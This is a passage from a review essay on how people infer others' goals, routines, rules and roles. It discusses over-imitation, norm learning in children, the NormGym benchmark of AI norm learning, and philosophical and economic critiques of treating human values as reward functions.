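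Mistakes about the mechanism cannot explain all over-imitation, because children sometimes copy steps they know are useless. Some copy an extra step even when the adult performs it after the reward is out of the box. In one study, children who had copied a useless step were more likely than the others to call it silly afterwards. Hoehl and colleagues discuss two social explanations. The first is that children copy to get on with the adult. Children who had seen one adult use the extra steps and another leave them out followed whichever adult stayed in the room.

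The second explanation is that children think the extra steps are what one is supposed to do. Children protest when a puppet leaves these steps out, and they sometimes call its way of opening the box wrong. The wish to be liked doesn't easily explain why they would correct someone else. *The Rationality of (Over)imitation* (Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy, 2018) proposes that children can understand the same demonstration at different levels. A child who thinks the point is to get the turtle out will accept any method, but one who thinks the point is to tap the box and then get the turtle out will see leaving out the tap as a mistake. Even then, children weigh other considerations. In an earlier experiment by Keupp and her colleagues, children copied the extra step less often when it meant the experimenter lost something valuable.

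Hoehl and colleagues conclude that causal beliefs and social motives both matter, and that how much each matters depends on the setting. The children who ignored the step on the separate half were alone, and the experimenter had earlier praised them for spotting useless steps. In other studies, where an adult stayed in the room, children copied steps that involved no physical contact with the reward.

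Over-imitation is therefore some evidence that children can learn what to do without inferring a reward function, but poor evidence that they copy without interpreting what they see. The child knows from the start that the adult wants the turtle. By watching, she comes to think either that the bolt has to come out, which is a belief about the box, or that one is supposed to pull it, which she takes to be a rule.

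### Behaviour that looks scripted

Children in these studies treat the adult's actions as deliberate, but people often think that someone is acting without much thought. Ullman and Bass (2024), in *The Detection of Automatic Behavior in Other People*, give the example of a barista who asks whether a customer wants milk. They think the customer doesn't work out which beliefs and desires led to the question, and that there are none to work out, because the barista is following a script.

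Ullman and Bass surveyed 2,962 people in the United States to find out how common such encounters are. They described two ways of acting, going through the motions or thinking about what one is doing and responding flexibly. They then asked participants to recall all their interactions over the past week, including those by phone and computer, and to estimate the percentage in which the other person had seemed to act automatically. The average was about 45 per cent, but most answers clustered around 30 per cent or around 70 per cent, and 45 per cent of participants put the figure at more than half. Age, sex, race, education, income and profession did not meaningfully predict which cluster a person fell into. People who reported more interactions gave very slightly lower estimates.

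Participants could also describe an example, and about 1,500 did. At least 35 per cent of the examples involved customer service, such as a shop owner who says the same few things on every visit. Others involved bosses, doctors, friends and spouses. One woman described how her husband answers her with "ahs" and "mmhmms" while he looks at his phone.

These figures measure how people perceive others, not how often the others really were acting automatically. The husband may have been listening, and the shop owner may choose his words with care every time. Memory probably distorts the estimates too, since people forget many dull exchanges. Ullman and Bass had also just told participants that people generally act in one of two ways, so the survey doesn't show how often people draw this distinction unprompted.

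In their second study, Ullman and Bass checked whether people agree about who seems scripted. They divided 1,566 participants into five groups and showed them short clips from a set of 90, including advertisements, cooking videos, news and video diaries. One group of 309 people rated how automatic the speaker seemed, and the other groups rated how informative, engaging, convincing or likeable the speaker was. When Ullman and Bass repeatedly split the first group into random halves and compared the average ratings of each clip, the mean correlation was 0.94. Participants took about as long to judge automaticity as the other qualities, between 5.5 and 6.5 seconds after the clip ended. Speakers who seemed scripted were somewhat more likely to seem informative (a correlation of 0.45), but automaticity was not significantly related to the other three qualities.

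The figure of 0.94 describes agreement between averages, and two individuals might agree much less. Each of the 309 participants watched clips from three of the nine categories, so about 100 people rated each clip and each half contained about 50 of them. Ullman and Bass acknowledge that the similar response times are weak evidence that the judgements are equally fast, because everyone had to watch to the end before answering and could have decided long before. The speakers were also mostly performing for a camera. Still, the study is good evidence that the clips contain cues that people respond to in similar ways. In other work, Ullman and Bass identified repetition, attention and a lack of "ums" and "ers" as possible cues.

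Neither study measured whether people stop thinking about someone's goals once they decide that she is following a script. Participants might think the barista is acting automatically and still assume that she wants to do her job. Ullman and Bass concede that their data don't rule this out, but reply that the explanation doesn't seem to need these additional mental states. Their reply appeals to simplicity, and researchers still need to compare the two possibilities in an experiment.

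### Actors as short programs

If observers do recognise scripts, a theory should explain how they work out which script someone is following. Jha and colleagues offer a method, called ROTE, that treats the actor as a short computer program. A person patrolling a building, for example, might be running the program "walk until you reach a wall, turn right, repeat". ROTE works in three steps:

1. A large language model receives a record of what the actor saw and did, and writes many short programs that might have produced the behaviour.
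2. Bayes' rule gives more weight to the programs that fit the record better.
3. ROTE runs the most probable programs from the current situation and combines their predictions according to their weights.

People don't follow the deterministic programs perfectly, so ROTE allows for slips. It assumes that the actor does what the program predicts with probability 1 − ε, and divides the remaining ε equally among the other actions. With six possible actions and ε = 0.1, each unpredicted action has a probability of 0.02. A program that correctly predicts five moves in a row gives those moves a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. A program that gets one of the five wrong gives them a probability of 0.9⁴ × 0.02, or about 0.013. If both programs were equally plausible beforehand, the first is now 45 times as probable as the second.

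ROTE makes the same kind of inference as inverse planning, except that its hypotheses are programs instead of goals and beliefs. When Jha and colleagues moved a simulated actor to a different grid, the programs ROTE had inferred on the old grid predicted the actor's moves better than the rival methods did. Finding the programs takes time, but running them is quick, so its speed advantage over methods that start afresh at each step grows with the number of predictions.

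To test ROTE on people, Jha and colleagues asked ten participants to play a simple game on a grid with coloured blocks. Each carried out ten tasks, such as patrolling clockwise or moving blocks of one colour to a corner. Another 25 people watched 20 steps of a player's behaviour and predicted the next five. ROTE's predictions were about as accurate as theirs overall. It did better on some repetitive tasks, such as going up and down, but worse on patrolling clockwise and on tasks with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

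The test favoured programs because the players were trying to follow ten scripts the researchers had written. The comparison with inverse planning is also weak. Jha and colleagues used AutoToM, which combines inverse planning with a language model. When it predicted players' moves several steps ahead, it was right about 16 per cent of the time with the best of three language models, roughly the same as guessing randomly among six actions. With the other two it scored zero, probably because of a technical failure. ROTE's best score on this task was 33 per cent.

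Even if ROTE outpredicted people in a fairer comparison, that would not show that people represent one another as programs, just as the close fits of the inverse planning models don't show that people do those models' calculations. Mistakes are more revealing, and ROTE's differed from those of the human predictors. People did better than ROTE on many of the tasks with a goal, which suggests that they were using something ROTE lacked, possibly an idea of what the player wanted. Jha and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether the structure of ROTE's programs matches how people reason about others.

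Programs and goals are also not sharply distinct. In one of the ten scripts, the actor finds the shortest path to a green block, picks it up and carries it to an empty corner. An observer who attributes this program to someone has in effect attributed a goal and a way of planning to reach it.

### Scripts as stored conclusions

A defender of inverse planning can reply that an observer's scripts may be the stored results of earlier inferences about goals. On his first morning, the man may have worked out that his colleague likes the farther café's coffee enough to walk there. After that he only needs to remember "nine o'clock, farther café". Ullman and Bass point out that it makes sense for people to store answers when making their own decisions, since nobody wants to calculate 7 × 5 from scratch every time, and the same could apply to thinking about others.

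Changing the circumstances would help test this reply. If the farther café closes for a week and the man remembers why she goes there, he will expect her to go to the corner café instead. He may have no idea what she will do if he remembers only her routine. An observer may well be able to predict in both ways. Ullman and Bass cite experiments by Samuel Gershman and colleagues in which people explained someone's poor choices by her habits. To do that, they needed some idea of what a better choice would have been.

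But some scripts are hard to learn by inferring goals. A German colleague of Ullman and Bass was astonished to learn that American shop workers who ask how he is do not want to know. "Why do they ask, then?" he wondered. He had made the obvious inference that someone who asks a question wants the answer. An American child can learn the exchange by hearing it many times, without making that inference. The reply may therefore hold for the woman's coffee but not for the cashier's greeting.

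## The view that observers learn rules and roles

According to a third view, people interpret much behaviour by asking which rules apply and what position each person holds, and they can often do this without forming an opinion about anyone's desires. For example, the German visitor who took a cashier's "How are you?" as a real question needed to know how American customers and shop workers are supposed to greet each other. Learning more about what this cashier wanted would not have helped him much.

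People tend to object when someone breaks a rule, but not when someone departs from a routine. If the woman in the café example stays at her desk one morning, her colleagues may be surprised, but nobody will object. If the staff are boycotting the corner café and she comes back with one of its paper cups, her colleagues probably will object. An observer who has learned her routine can predict where she will be at nine, while one who has learned about the boycott also knows what he and the next new employee must not do, and how people will react if either does it.

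### The institutional stance

In *The Institutional Stance*, Jara-Ettinger and Dunham (2025) argue that people have two equally powerful intuitive theories for making sense of one another. One is theory of mind, which they call the "mentalistic stance". The other is the "institutional stance", in which people see a social situation as a set of interlocking roles that constrain what people do through "rule-like behavioral expectations".

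Jara-Ettinger had proposed in 2019 that theory of mind is inverse reinforcement learning. The two proposals are compatible because they cover different behaviour. The mentalistic stance applies to individuals whose behaviour is unconstrained, such as someone deciding where to have lunch on a day off, and the institutional stance applies to the constrained behaviour of people in social collectives, such as a judge passing sentence. Jara-Ettinger and Dunham think that human social understanding comes from the interplay of the two stances.

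Suppose a judge sends a weeping man to prison. An observer who knows nothing about courts might conclude that she dislikes him. An observer who knows what judges do learns very little about her feelings, but can guess that the offence was serious and knows roughly what to expect from a different judge tomorrow.

Learning roles also saves effort. Someone who has watched a few nurses on a ward can predict much of what the other 50 will do, without working out what each of them wants. An inverse planner could generalise in a similar way by assuming that nurses have similar desires. But if the planner thought nurses handed out medicines because they enjoyed it, it would expect them to do so when they were off duty too.

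Jara-Ettinger and Dunham argue that a "generative grammar" supports the institutional stance. In linguistics, a generative grammar is a limited set of rules that lets a speaker build an unlimited number of sentences. Someone with a grammar of institutions could likewise build a model of a group he has never met. For example, a child who hears that Ms Reed is the deputy head of his new school can work out that she is in charge when the head is away, and that a teacher can't overrule her. Jara-Ettinger and Dunham say that the stance emerges early in development and has precursors in other social species, but that only humans have the full generative capacity. They add that people use it to create and change institutions as well as to understand them.

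Some roles make new actions possible, such as signing an executive order, scoring a goal or officiating at a wedding. *Institutional Actors*, by Noyes, Keil and Dunham, uses these examples and investigates whether children understand that people can perform such actions only when their community recognises them as holding the role. A woman who kicks a ball between two posts in an empty park has made the right movement but hasn't scored a goal. A reward function defined over movements and places would not distinguish her kick from a goal. To capture the difference, a modeller would have to add the role to her description of the situation.

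*The Institutional Stance* is a theoretical proposal. Testing the claim that people have a second, separate capacity requires experiments in which a person's role and her desires lead to different predictions. Research on children supports a more basic part of the view, that people start looking for rules early in life and find them very readily.

### From "is" to "ought"

A child can copy an adult without thinking there is a right way to act. In *The Sources of Normativity*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) therefore observed whether children correct somebody else. In their first study, 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds in Germany learned simple games. In one game, "daxing", an adult used a bat to push a block across a board until it fell into a gutter. The adult also tipped the board so that the block slid in, and treated this as a mistake. Then a puppet announced that he was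 going to dax, and tipped the board. In the comparison tasks, the adult presented both methods as equally acceptable, and the puppet said only that he was going to show the child something.

Rakoczy and colleagues distinguished objections in normative words, such as "It does not go like this!", from simple commands, such as "Take the stick!" The three-year-olds made more normative objections when Max had broken a rule than when he did the same thing where there was no rule. The two-year-olds showed no detectable difference. When the researchers counted commands as well, children across the two age groups protested more when Max had broken a rule, with no detectable difference between the groups.

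In the second study, the same action was right or wrong depending on what Max had announced. Another 24 three-year-olds learned a game with building blocks, and Max then used the blocks to build something. The children protested more if he had announced that he would join the game than if he had said he would rather build. Another 24 two-year-olds, who learned simpler games, showed the same difference, but their protests were commands. Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013) describe young children's grasp of such rules as "agent-neutral", meaning that children apply a rule to anyone who takes part.

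Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, question how much this method reveals about early normative understanding. One difficulty is that Max's announcement tells children his goal as well as the rule, so a child who shouts "Take the stick!" may be helping him to succeed, just as she might if he were putting a shoe on the wrong foot. In the first study, the children who had been most willing to help Max with practical mistakes during the warm-up also tended to protest more during the games. The correlation was 0.32 after Rakoczy and colleagues controlled for age.

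Max gives no such clue in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016). Each of its two experiments tested 48 three-year-olds in three groups of 16. In the second experiment, an adult rummaged in a rubbish bag, laughed at what she found, and did something pointless with it, such as using a branch to pull a piece of bark towards her. For one group, she first caught the child's eye and said "Look!" For another, she was a stranger at the next table who paid the child no attention. For the third, the stranger moved the bark by accident and said "Oops!" Max, who had been asleep, then asked for the objects, said "Now I have that!" and moved the bark in a slightly different way. The first experiment was similar, but the objects came from the adult's own bag and some looked made for a purpose.

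Each child saw four such actions. The table gives the average number of times that children protested.

| What the adult did | Objects from her own bag | Objects from the rubbish |
|---|---|---|
| Acted deliberately and showed the child | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| Acted deliberately and ignored the child | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| Acted by accident | 0.38 | 0.19 |

In both experiments, children protested more after deliberate actions than after accidental ones. Whether the adult had been teaching them made no detectable difference, but with 16 children in a group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The adult had made up the actions, so the children were inferring a rule that did not exist. Schmidt and colleagues call the children "promiscuous normativists".

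The protests were also infrequent. With the rubbish, children who had seen a deliberate action objected less than once in four opportunities, which Schmidt and colleagues think may be partly due to shyness. They counted any protest that treated the adult's action as the standard, including commands, silent demonstrations and telling tales, so some protests didn't use words like "wrong" or "should". Their explanation applies to deliberate actions with no obvious purpose, where the action itself appears to be the point, and they don't believe that children see a rule in everything adults do. Inverse planning explains little in such cases, because the observer can't see what the effort was for. Over-imitation may have a similar source, since some of the children who copy useless steps also object when a puppet leaves them out.

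### Infants, majorities and new neighbourhoods

Infants are too young to protest, so *Preverbal infants’ understanding of social norms* (Köster and Hepach, 2024) measured their pupils, which widen when something surprises them. The 11-month-olds watched cartoons in which one character knocked two balls together, a second did the same, and the first welcomed the second. A third character then either did the same or threw the balls in the air, and the first two either welcomed it or turned away angrily. The pupils of the 29 infants in the analysis widened more when the pair rejected a character who had conformed, or welcomed one who had not. Neither the unusual action nor the angry reaction had a detectable effect on its own.

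Köster and Hepach also predicted that the infants would look longer at the unexpected endings, but found no such effect. In another set of cartoons, the balls moved by themselves, either consistently or not, before the characters reacted. The infants' pupils showed no effect here, which suggests that the infants were not just matching consistency with happy faces. But this comparison used one trial of each kind and only 20 infants, so it was much less sensitive than the main test. Köster and Hepach also acknowledge that the infants may have expected characters who act alike to get along, without thinking that anyone ought to act alike.

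If young children learn rules from approval and disapproval, a group's reaction should affect whom they copy. Turner, Nielsen and Collier-Baker (2014), in *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children*, tested this with 44 three-year-olds in Australia. Most of them saw videos in which four adults used a slow method to get a toy out of a box and a fifth used a quick one. The four then reacted to the fifth with approval, disapproval or neither. The children preferred to copy the majority whatever the reaction. Each condition had only 11 children, so the study could have missed a small effect, but the result suggests that three-year-olds pay more attention to what most people do than to what those people approve of.

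Explicit approval seems to matter more as children get older. Schroeder, Darling and Blake (2025), in *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, describe a study by House and colleagues of children aged 4 to 15 in six societies. The children watched a local adult say either that the generous option was right and the selfish one wrong, or that both were fine. Children chose the generous option more often after hearing that it was right. This effect emerged between the ages of six and eight and grew stronger with age.

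Schroeder and colleagues studied 99 children aged nine to eleven from the Boston area, who took a slideshow tour of an invented "Neighborhood X". Half saw people doing things like cleaning up graffiti, and half saw closely matched scenes of people doing things like spraying it. The children then estimated how many people there would recycle, litter or do three other things. The two groups gave very different answers, even about behaviour that had not appeared in the slides. When asked to share with a child from Neighborhood X, children who thought the neighbourhood was more considerate gave more. Their willingness to help the researchers with a tedious task afterwards depended more on what they thought of their own neighbourhoods than on their view of Neighborhood X.

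This experiment bears on the choice claim, the idea that observers decide what to do by inferring rewards. The children appear to have adapted their behaviour to a place after watching it for a few minutes, without any information about what its residents found rewarding. But they may have been reasoning about character instead of following a local rule. A child who saw people spraying graffiti may have concluded that they were selfish, and given less because she thought they didn't deserve more.

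Outside the laboratory, children can also be told the rules. In *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues (2026) interviewed 66 adults in two villages in the Republic of the Congo, where BaYaka foragers live alongside Bandongo fisher-farmers. The Bandongo mostly said they had learned how to share by instruction, while the BaYaka mostly said they had learned by observation and imitation. Both groups were recalling events from long ago. Lew-Levy and colleagues suggest that the difference may reflect how complex each group's norms are. Among the BaYaka, anyone who has something is obliged to share it. Bandongo obligations depend on how people are related, and families keep track of debts, so the rules would be hard to learn just by watching people share food.

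### Finding the right rule

Several rules usually fit the same examples. The philosopher Shaun Nichols and his colleagues have argued that people choose between them by statistical reasoning, in which a narrow rule that fits the examples has an advantage over a broad one.

Suppose the new employee has noticed that his colleagues object to certain purchases, and he considers two possible rules. The narrow rule forbids buying any of the four things sold at the corner café (coffee, tea, sandwiches and cakes). The broad rule also covers the bakery next door, which has the same owner and sells four other kinds of food, so it forbids eight kinds of purchase. Over the next month he hears three complaints, all about things from the café.

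If each complaint is equally likely to concern any purchase the rule forbids, each particular complaint has a probability of 1/4 under the narrow rule, and all three together have a probability of (1/4)³ = 1/64. Under the broad rule, the probability of all three is (1/8)³ = 1/512. The complaints are therefore eight times as likely under the narrow rule. If he thought the two rules equally likely at first, he should now be 89 per cent sure of the narrow one. In other words, if the bakery were off limits too, it would be odd that nobody had yet got into trouble for going there.

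The inference depends on how the examples arise. If the bakery opens only at weekends, the absence of complaints about it is not evidence for the narrow rule. The employee would also learn nothing about the bakery if he picked three things from the café himself and asked whether each was allowed, because both rules give the same three answers. A single complaint about a loaf from the bakery would rule out the narrow rule.

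*Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) applied this reasoning to the ethical distinction between bringing about an outcome and allowing it. A rule about acts might forbid people to leave dirty mugs in the sink. A broader rule about outcomes might require that there be no dirty mugs in the sink, so that someone who walks past another person's mug also breaks it. Participants saw examples of people breaking an unfamiliar rule and had to work out what the rule was. When all the examples showed people bringing about an outcome, participants mostly inferred that the rule did not cover allowing it. When some of the examples showed people allowing the outcome, participants inferred the broader rule.

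Many moral rules forbid people from doing something without requiring them to prevent it. People generally think it worse to steal than to fail to prevent a theft, for example. Some theorists have suggested that humans are born with a tendency to draw this distinction. Nichols and his colleagues suggest that children could learn it from how adults correct them. Adults nearly always correct children for something they have done, so a child who reasons statistically will infer rules about acts.

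A preference for narrow rules can't fully explain why participants inferred a rule about acts from only one example. If the broad rule covers twice as many cases, one example favours the narrow rule by just 2 to 1. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, propose that people have also learned what rules are generally like. They taught participants three rules about acts or three about outcomes, then gave them a new rule to work out. Those who had learned the rules about outcomes were more likely to think that the new one was about an outcome too, and three such rules had more effect than one. The bias therefore responds to evidence, as it should if people learned it. The experiments can't show that they did, since adults have already learned many rules, and an innate bias might also respond to evidence.

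Learners also have to decide about cases that no rule mentions. If a sign at a swimming pool says "No running, no diving, no glass bottles", most people will assume that they are allowed to float on their backs. If it says "Visitors may use the small pool and the showers", they will assume that the large pool is closed to them. Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, found in several experiments that people who had learned prohibitions assumed that everything else was allowed, while people who had learned permissions assumed that everything else was forbidden.

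Nichols and Gaus had predicted this by considering how a helpful teacher would choose what to say. If 17 of the 20 things people might do at a pool are allowed, listing the three forbidden ones is quicker. A list of prohibitions therefore suggests that most things are allowed. This inference has no obvious counterpart when working out someone's tastes. A man who learns that his colleague dislikes three kinds of cake can't safely conclude that she likes all the others.

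### What praise and punishment add

Behaviour alone often doesn't show whether there is a rule. If everyone leaves the office by the side door, using that door may be compulsory, or it may just be closer to the station. A reprimand for someone who uses the front door helps to settle which. In reinforcement learning terms, the simplest reading of the reprimand is that it is a negative reward, which makes people less likely to repeat what they did, but people may also treat it as a message.

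The two interpretations lead to different ways of teaching. Suppose someone is training a dog to stay on a garden path. She scolds it mildly when it steps onto the flowers (−1) and praises it warmly when it comes back (+2). A dog that wants as much reward as possible should keep stepping off and on, gaining 1 each time. A dog that takes the praise as a sign of where she wants it will stay on the path. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) built models of both kinds of learner and compared them with how people teach. Across three sets of experiments, people strongly tended to use praise and punishment as communication, even where a reward-seeking learner could exploit their feedback as the first dog does.

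These experiments show what teachers mean by their feedback. Learners may not understand it in the same way, and whether they do matters a great deal for learning ethics. A child who treats a scolding as information about what is wrong has a reason not to do the thing even when she is alone, whereas a child who treats it as a penalty has a reason not to get caught.

If punishment is a message, observers have to consider who is sending it. Radkani and Saxe (2023), in *What people learn from punishment*, propose that observers draw conclusions about the act and the punisher at the same time. Suppose a manager reprimands someone for using the front door. A fair manager would do this with probability 0.8 if it was wrong to use the door and 0.1 if it was not. A spiteful manager would do it with probability 0.8 either way. An employee who starts out undecided about the door will draw different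 conclusions depending on his opinion of the manager:

- If he is 90 per cent sure that the manager is fair, the reprimand raises his probability that using the door was wrong from 0.50 to 0.82.
- If he thinks the manager equally likely to be fair or spiteful, it rises only to 0.64, and his probability that the manager is fair falls from 0.50 to 0.36.

The reprimand would damage the manager's reputation much less if the employee was already sure that people shouldn't use that door. Radkani and Saxe told participants about punishment in unfamiliar societies and varied what they believed beforehand about the act and the authority. The participants revised both opinions together, much as this kind of model predicts. Two people who see the same punishment can therefore disagree more than before, because one now thinks worse of the act and the other thinks worse of the authority.

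### Watching other people get into trouble

People can learn norms from their own mistakes, from the sanctions others receive, and from what others do unpunished. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on which of these sources people rely on. It uses a simulated world to test whether AI models can learn local norms, and human participants to check that the norms can be learned. A newcomer enters a café and has to run simple errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The community has a hidden, arbitrary norm, such as leaving by the left door or queuing in a zigzag. The newcomer can break the norm, but anyone who does so gets a red X that everyone can see.

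Fifty people recruited online each tried to learn two such norms. Afterwards, they reported relying mainly on watching others, or equally on what happened to others and what happened to themselves. We would expect this if people look for rules that apply to everyone, since another person's red X is then as informative as their own. But their reports are weak evidence of how they learned, because people often can't tell which information influenced them. Li and colleagues report only the best human result for each norm, so the study doesn't show how well people did on average. In those best results, people finished the errands without breaking the norm 88 per cent of the time.

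The researchers tracked the AI models more closely by asking them to state the norm at every step. The models' answers improved most after their own violations, less after other characters' violations, and hardly at all after they saw others complying. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol said that it had to keep its distance from members of other groups. It saw other characters ignore this supposed rule 173 times without punishment, and changed its answer only after getting a red X itself. The best model in the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, finished its errands without a violation 55 per cent of the time. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

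### Rules as another kind of hypothesis

A defender of inverse planning can reply that learning rules is the same kind of inference. The employee who worked out that the bakery was allowed and the one who wondered about his manager were both using Bayes' rule. Li and colleagues cite earlier work that models the learning of shared norms as Bayesian inference about rules. A modeller can also turn any rule into part of a reward function, as Li and colleagues do in NormGym. The newcomer earns 10 for each of two goals and loses 20 for each violation, so one violation cancels the reward for both goals.

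The reply is correct about the method, but it doesn't settle what observers infer. Unlike a preference, which belongs to one person, a rule belongs to a group or a position. Suppose the woman who walks to the farther café leaves the firm and someone else takes her job. If the man thinks she walked there because of the boycott, he will expect her successor to do the same, but he has little reason to expect this if he thinks she just liked the coffee. The boycott also gives him a reason to avoid the corner café himself, even if he prefers its coffee.

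A modeller could reproduce all this by giving everyone at the firm the same penalty for going to the corner café and removing it when they leave the firm. But she would then be supplying the rule and the fact that it applies to employees, both of which observers have to learn. The rules-and-roles view tries to explain how they do so. It leaves open whether observers think a rule can be outweighed, as a penalty can.

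Learning rules also depends on understanding minds. The three-year-olds in Schmidt and colleagues' study inferred a rule from a deliberate action and seldom from an accident, so they must have noticed some difference between what the adult meant to do and what just happened. People who learn from punishment have to think about the punisher's motives. These findings fit Jara-Ettinger and Dunham's idea that two stances interact, but they would also fit a single system that infers desires and rules together.

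The studies of children leave this question open, because they compared children's reactions in different situations but did not test whether an inverse planning model could predict those reactions. With a shared penalty, such a model might account quite well for the office boycott. It would account less well for a child's objection to how a puppet pulls a piece of bark across a table, when neither the child nor the puppet has anything to lose.

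## The view that human values are not reward functions

The man who watches his colleague walk past the corner café may explain her behaviour by rewards, routines or rules, and he may be wrong about what motivates her. Many economists and computer scientists think that a reward function, or the closely related utility function, can describe what people want. Critics in philosophy, psychology and AI research argue that what people want depends on the situation and on other people, and that some pairs of options have no ranking.

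Most of the mathematics is relevant only to the weak version of the claim about values, which is that people choose as if they were maximising a reward function. The strong version is that people's values are themselves a reward function.

### From choices to numbers

Economists usually infer what people prefer from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises the idea that people maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, but still calls the approach "wildly successful" and the bedrock of modern economics.

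In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive numerical utilities from choices. Suppose the woman can choose between a coffee from the corner café and a gamble that gives her the farther café's coffee with probability p and no coffee otherwise. She takes the gamble when p is close to 1 and the corner café's coffee when p is close to 0. If she finds the two options equally good at p = 0.6, we can assign a utility of 0 to no coffee, 1 to the farther café's coffee and 0.6 to the corner café's coffee.

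The method works if her preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two options, she prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if she likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as juice, she likes tea at least as much as juice.
- Independence: if she prefers an apple to a banana, she also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
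- Continuity: if she ranks three options, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good to her as the middle one.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks every gamble as she does. Economists call results of this kind representation theorems. The theorem determines the utilities except for the choice of a zero and a unit, so 20, 50 and 70 would describe the woman's preferences as well as 0, 0.6 and 1.

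The 0.6 is therefore not an amount of pleasure. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the words of a language. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing when they express the same preferences. If they are right, the strong values claim is much weaker, because calling the woman's values a reward function means little more than that her preferences satisfy certain axioms.

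### From utilities to rewards

A utility function can assign a single number to a whole day. With a reward function, that number must be the sum of rewards for separate moments, which is a stricter requirement. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in his reward hypothesis that all goals and purposes meet this requirement because they amount to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal.

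Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, proved exactly when this is true, given one way of making the hypothesis precise. They consider preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. A reward that depends only on the latest experience can express such preferences if and only if they satisfy the four axioms and a fifth, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. The utility of an experience t followed by a history h is then

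u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for t, and γ(t), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the later events count. If we compare two ways in which events might continue, h and k, the reward for t cancels out:

u(t, then h) − u(t, then k) = γ(t) [u(h) − u(k)]

So an earlier experience can weaken or remove a preference between two continuations, but never reverse it. Suppose the woman prefers a bun to a sandwich at noon. If she satisfies the fifth axiom, eating a bun at eleven can't make her prefer the sandwich unless it changes something she still notices at noon, such as how full she feels.

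People often violate even the first four axioms, but Bowling and colleagues reply that having a goal is different from pursuing it well. The distinction is sound, but it makes it harder to test whether human values are reward functions. Someone who attributes every violation to poor execution can no longer use choices to find out whether a person has a reward function. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), which uses similar axioms, warns that inverse reinforcement learning may give poor results unless researchers are sure that the person's preferences satisfy the axioms.

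### A common scale in the brain

The strong values claim would be more plausible if the brain put all options on one scale before choosing, and some evidence suggests that it does. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad (2006) recorded single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. Some neurons fired more strongly the more the monkey valued the juice it chose, whichever juice that was. In brain scans of people, activity in a nearby region rises with how much they want something, for goods as different as snacks and money.

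Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv (2021) doubt that the brain stores economic values of this kind or uses them by default. Brain activity that rises and falls with value may not be what causes the choice. Hayden and Niv suggest that people and animals can learn directly what to do in each situation, which reinforcement learning researchers call learning a policy. They also point to research on rules of thumb that let people choose without valuing the options. For example, the woman might turn left at the bank every morning without her brain comparing the values of two coffees.

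Psychologists have a standard test for whether an animal is following a policy of this sort. Abel and Ho describe a version in which a rat learns to find water in a maze and the experimenter then moves the water. A rat acting from habit keeps going to the old place, while a rat that stops going there seems to have been going there to get the water. But a rat can have water as its goal without assigning water a number it could compare with a number for cheese. Hayden and Niv doubt that there is such a common scale, and evidence that animals have goals doesn't show that there is one.

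### Preferences made on the spot

Experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic began publishing in 1971 challenge the idea of a stored ranking more directly. They offered people two bets of similar worth, one with a good chance of a small prize and one with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one when asked to price both.

Suppose a man values the safer bet at exactly $8 and the riskier one at exactly $12. If he prefers $12 to $8, transitivity requires him to prefer the riskier bet, yet he has just chosen the safer one. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for one, and that how they are asked affects the result. Naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing between bets draws attention to the chance of winning.

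The available options matter too. Under the softmax rule that the inverse planners use, the relative probability of two options depends only on their own utilities:

P(a) / P(b) = exp(β [U(a) − U(b)])

Nothing else on the menu appears in this formula, but marketing researchers have known since the early 1980s that adding a third option can change which of two others people favour. If a café sells a small coffee for $3 and a large for $5, some customers will buy each. If the café adds a medium coffee, also for $5, hardly anyone will buy the medium, but more people are likely to choose the large, which now looks like a bargain.

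These findings don't prove that people lack a stable ranking. The man may have one and be bad at naming prices, and the customers may use the medium coffee as a clue to what a fair price is. A modeller could also let each utility depend on the menu and the question, but she would then have to measure the utilities again for every menu and question, which removes most of the reason for using them.

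### What a single number leaves out

Tan and colleagues also object that anyone who represents a person's values as a reward function normally assumes that her preferences are static, complete, and independent of context and other people.

Tan and colleagues illustrate incomplete preferences with someone who must either stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to one that offers material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better. Philosophers test whether she finds them equally good by imagining a small improvement to one, such as an extra $100 for moving. If the options were equally good to her, she should now prefer to move. If she doesn't, she has what Tan and colleagues call a preferential gap. A reward function can't represent this gap because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. *Three Dogmas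 of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same point, that a reward function can encode only goals whose outcomes are always comparable.

People also change what they want, sometimes deliberately, as when someone practises an art form in order to appreciate it. The same person wants different things as a parent and as an employee. Many preferences also concern other people. When someone follows a social norm for convenience, other people affect only how she pursues her goals, but a parent's concern for a child is part of what the parent values.

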